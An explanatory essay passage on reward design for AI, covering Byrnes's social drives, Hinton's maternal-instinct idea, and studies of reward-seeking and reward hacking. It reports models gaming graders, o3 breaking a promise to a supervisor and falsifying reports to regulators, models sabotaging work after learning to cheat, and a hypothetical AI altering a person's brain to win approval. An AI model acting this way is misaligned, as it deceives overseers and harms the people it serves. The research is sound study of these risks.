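Any AI with these rewards has to apply them to the right beings. In Byrnes's view, people's inborn detectors for one another respond reliably to relatives and not at all to bacteria, but make mistakes in both directions for cases in between. Slave owners ignored the suffering of slaves, and an AI might similarly ignore people. It might also spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

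The reward can lead to some of these mistakes. As Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1*, seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and looking away relieves that feeling just as helping does. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really doing fine. He thinks Approval Reward partly counteracts this, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

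His next worry is that decent behaviour may depend on a rough balance of power. Suppose an AI could help someone who is struggling with a novel in three ways, with these invented effects:

| Plan | Pleasure the writer will feel | Approval the writer will feel afterwards | The writer's opinion if asked beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the novel | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug the writer | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
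| Drug the writer and alter their brain so that they approve | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

If only pleasure counts, both plans with drugs score higher than helping. Adding the approval the writer will feel afterwards gives totals of 0.8, 0.1 and 1.8, so the most sinister plan scores highest. An ordinary person who wants admiration can't alter anyone's brain like this, but a superintelligence might.

Byrnes considers the answer that pride works more like the last column. If the AI adds the writer's opinion beforehand, the totals are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and it helps with the novel. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose opinion they cannot change. But Byrnes also takes seriously the possibility that pride needs occasional contact with people who could really catch and shame the wrongdoer. He concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power,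 but only in certain setups.

The remaining danger is that the desire for a particular outcome outweighs pride. If pleasure counts three times as much as the writer's opinion beforehand, the totals become 1.4, 1.9 and 1.8, and the AI chooses the drug. An AI that respected social norms might also shift them gradually until people accepted the drug. Byrnes replies that an AI capable of planning would notice the pattern, and that some strength of Sympathy Reward must have an effect without overwhelming everything else. He doesn't know where that range is, and it would be hard to find by experiment because the failure might appear only once the AI was powerful.

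Byrnes tentatively suggests a way to make an AI take pride in honesty. A person can become proud of knowing about wine by admiring people who know about it, or by loving wine first, then admiring others who share the enthusiasm, and so coming to see the knowledge as admirable in themselves. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI. An AI that sought approval directly would probably learn to seem honest, since that is what earns approval. One with an innate dislike of confusion might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He admits that this idea is convoluted and that he copied it partly from his own temperament.

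### Hinton's maternal instinct

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed maternal instinct as a different model. Marblestone reports in Asterisk that Hinton became more hopeful about AI because this instinct gives a baby mammal a great deal of control over a stronger and more intelligent mother. The example addresses Byrnes's worry about unequal power, since the mother has far more power than the baby.

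Marblestone thinks the idea sounds wacky but could become a research programme. Neuroscientists could compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts and look for what makes one species more caring. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers people might not transfer to an artificial superintelligence.

Maternal care depends on circumstances, as the infanticide figures that Sotala cites show. It can also be directed at the wrong object. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. A designer who copied the instinct would have to make care less conditional than it is in mammals and tie it to something harder to fake.

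### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

A wolf can't want its reward signals as such, because it has no concept of them. A language model can learn a lot about how developers train language models, so it could form a concept of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. It might then pursue a high score instead of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

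Observation alone can't reveal this tendency, because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made the two conflict:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook passages in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite.
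2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

For a feature such as single quotation marks in computer code, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

In each copy, the grader prefers one quote style, single or double, and the opposing authority prefers the other. Without this opposition, a model might use the grader's preferred style only because it had inferred that users would like it too. The researchers trained the beliefs in instead of stating them in the prompt because models sometimes recognised a stated preference as a test and acted accordingly.

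They applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Using three harmless features of coding style, they compared the grader with three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew in two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed in the other two.

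The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
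| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behaviour little. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, even though those documents also described leaders who wanted the task finished. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

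Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had each trained to please one authority, either the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. On one style feature, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

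OpenAI's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes one case in which a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

These experiments give good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader. They don't show that it came to value a high score for its own sake, because the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The check on contraception suggests a way to tell them apart. A model could learn from similar documents that a grader will still score its answers but that the scores will never again affect any model. It should then keep chasing the score if it values approval for its own sake, and stop if approval was only a means to another goal.

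Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seekers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

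In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out very rare. Suppose an AI trains on 100 kinds of task, with ten attempts at each. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward at most ten times, while working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all 1,000 attempts.

But sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works nearly everywhere, so varied training should discourage narrow tricks more than good intentions. Reward-seeking has an advantage over good intentions mainly where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would score as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help. In this technique, developers tell a model during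 training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in that setting, so that doing so no longer conflicts with its instructions.

Measurements could help show which motives training favours. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues note that most arguments about how traits spread during reinforcement learning are still qualitative. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

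Researchers also disagree about how much other misbehaviour follows once a model has learned to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Three measures each reduced this misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models, the models cheated consistently but showed the wider misbehaviour less consistently.

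### Whether powerful AI needs brain-like rewards

Byrnes's plans matter most if powerful AI turns out to work like a brain. He expects researchers to return to brain-like designs because language models have limits that people don't. In 2025 he wrote that people can found and run companies while language models can't. He also pointed out that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, whereas developing self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion.

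Language models have since weakened the first half of that argument. By late 2026 they were solving famous open problems in mathematics, and agents built on them often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers train these models mainly to predict text and then to score well on tasks, with no rewards for play, company or imitation. These abilities evidently don't require a brain-like reward system. Marblestone accepted in Asterisk that if large language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little bearing on AI safety.

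Developers can also reward a language model for something a genome can't point to, such as honesty, by having a second model judge whether each answer was honest. OpenAI researchers did something close to this in 2026, using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The training improved scores on several broader tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after 100 steps of training. They found much weaker effects in other models, possibly because the training data was too poor or because newer models had less room to improve.

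This is encouraging evidence that fairly simple rewards can improve behaviour beyond the situations used in training. But a model that had learned to please graders would also score well on tests of honesty, so we can't tell from better scores alone what the model wants. Byrnes's problem, that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, applies to language models as much as to brains.

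Brains and language models also differ in what happens after the reward stops. An animal keeps learning, so a desire for something that no longer predicts reward should eventually fade. Marblestone notes that current AI models can't learn continuously and that their knowledge is fixed once training ends. A language model that came to want high scores during training could therefore keep wanting them in use, when no grader is there to reward or correct it.
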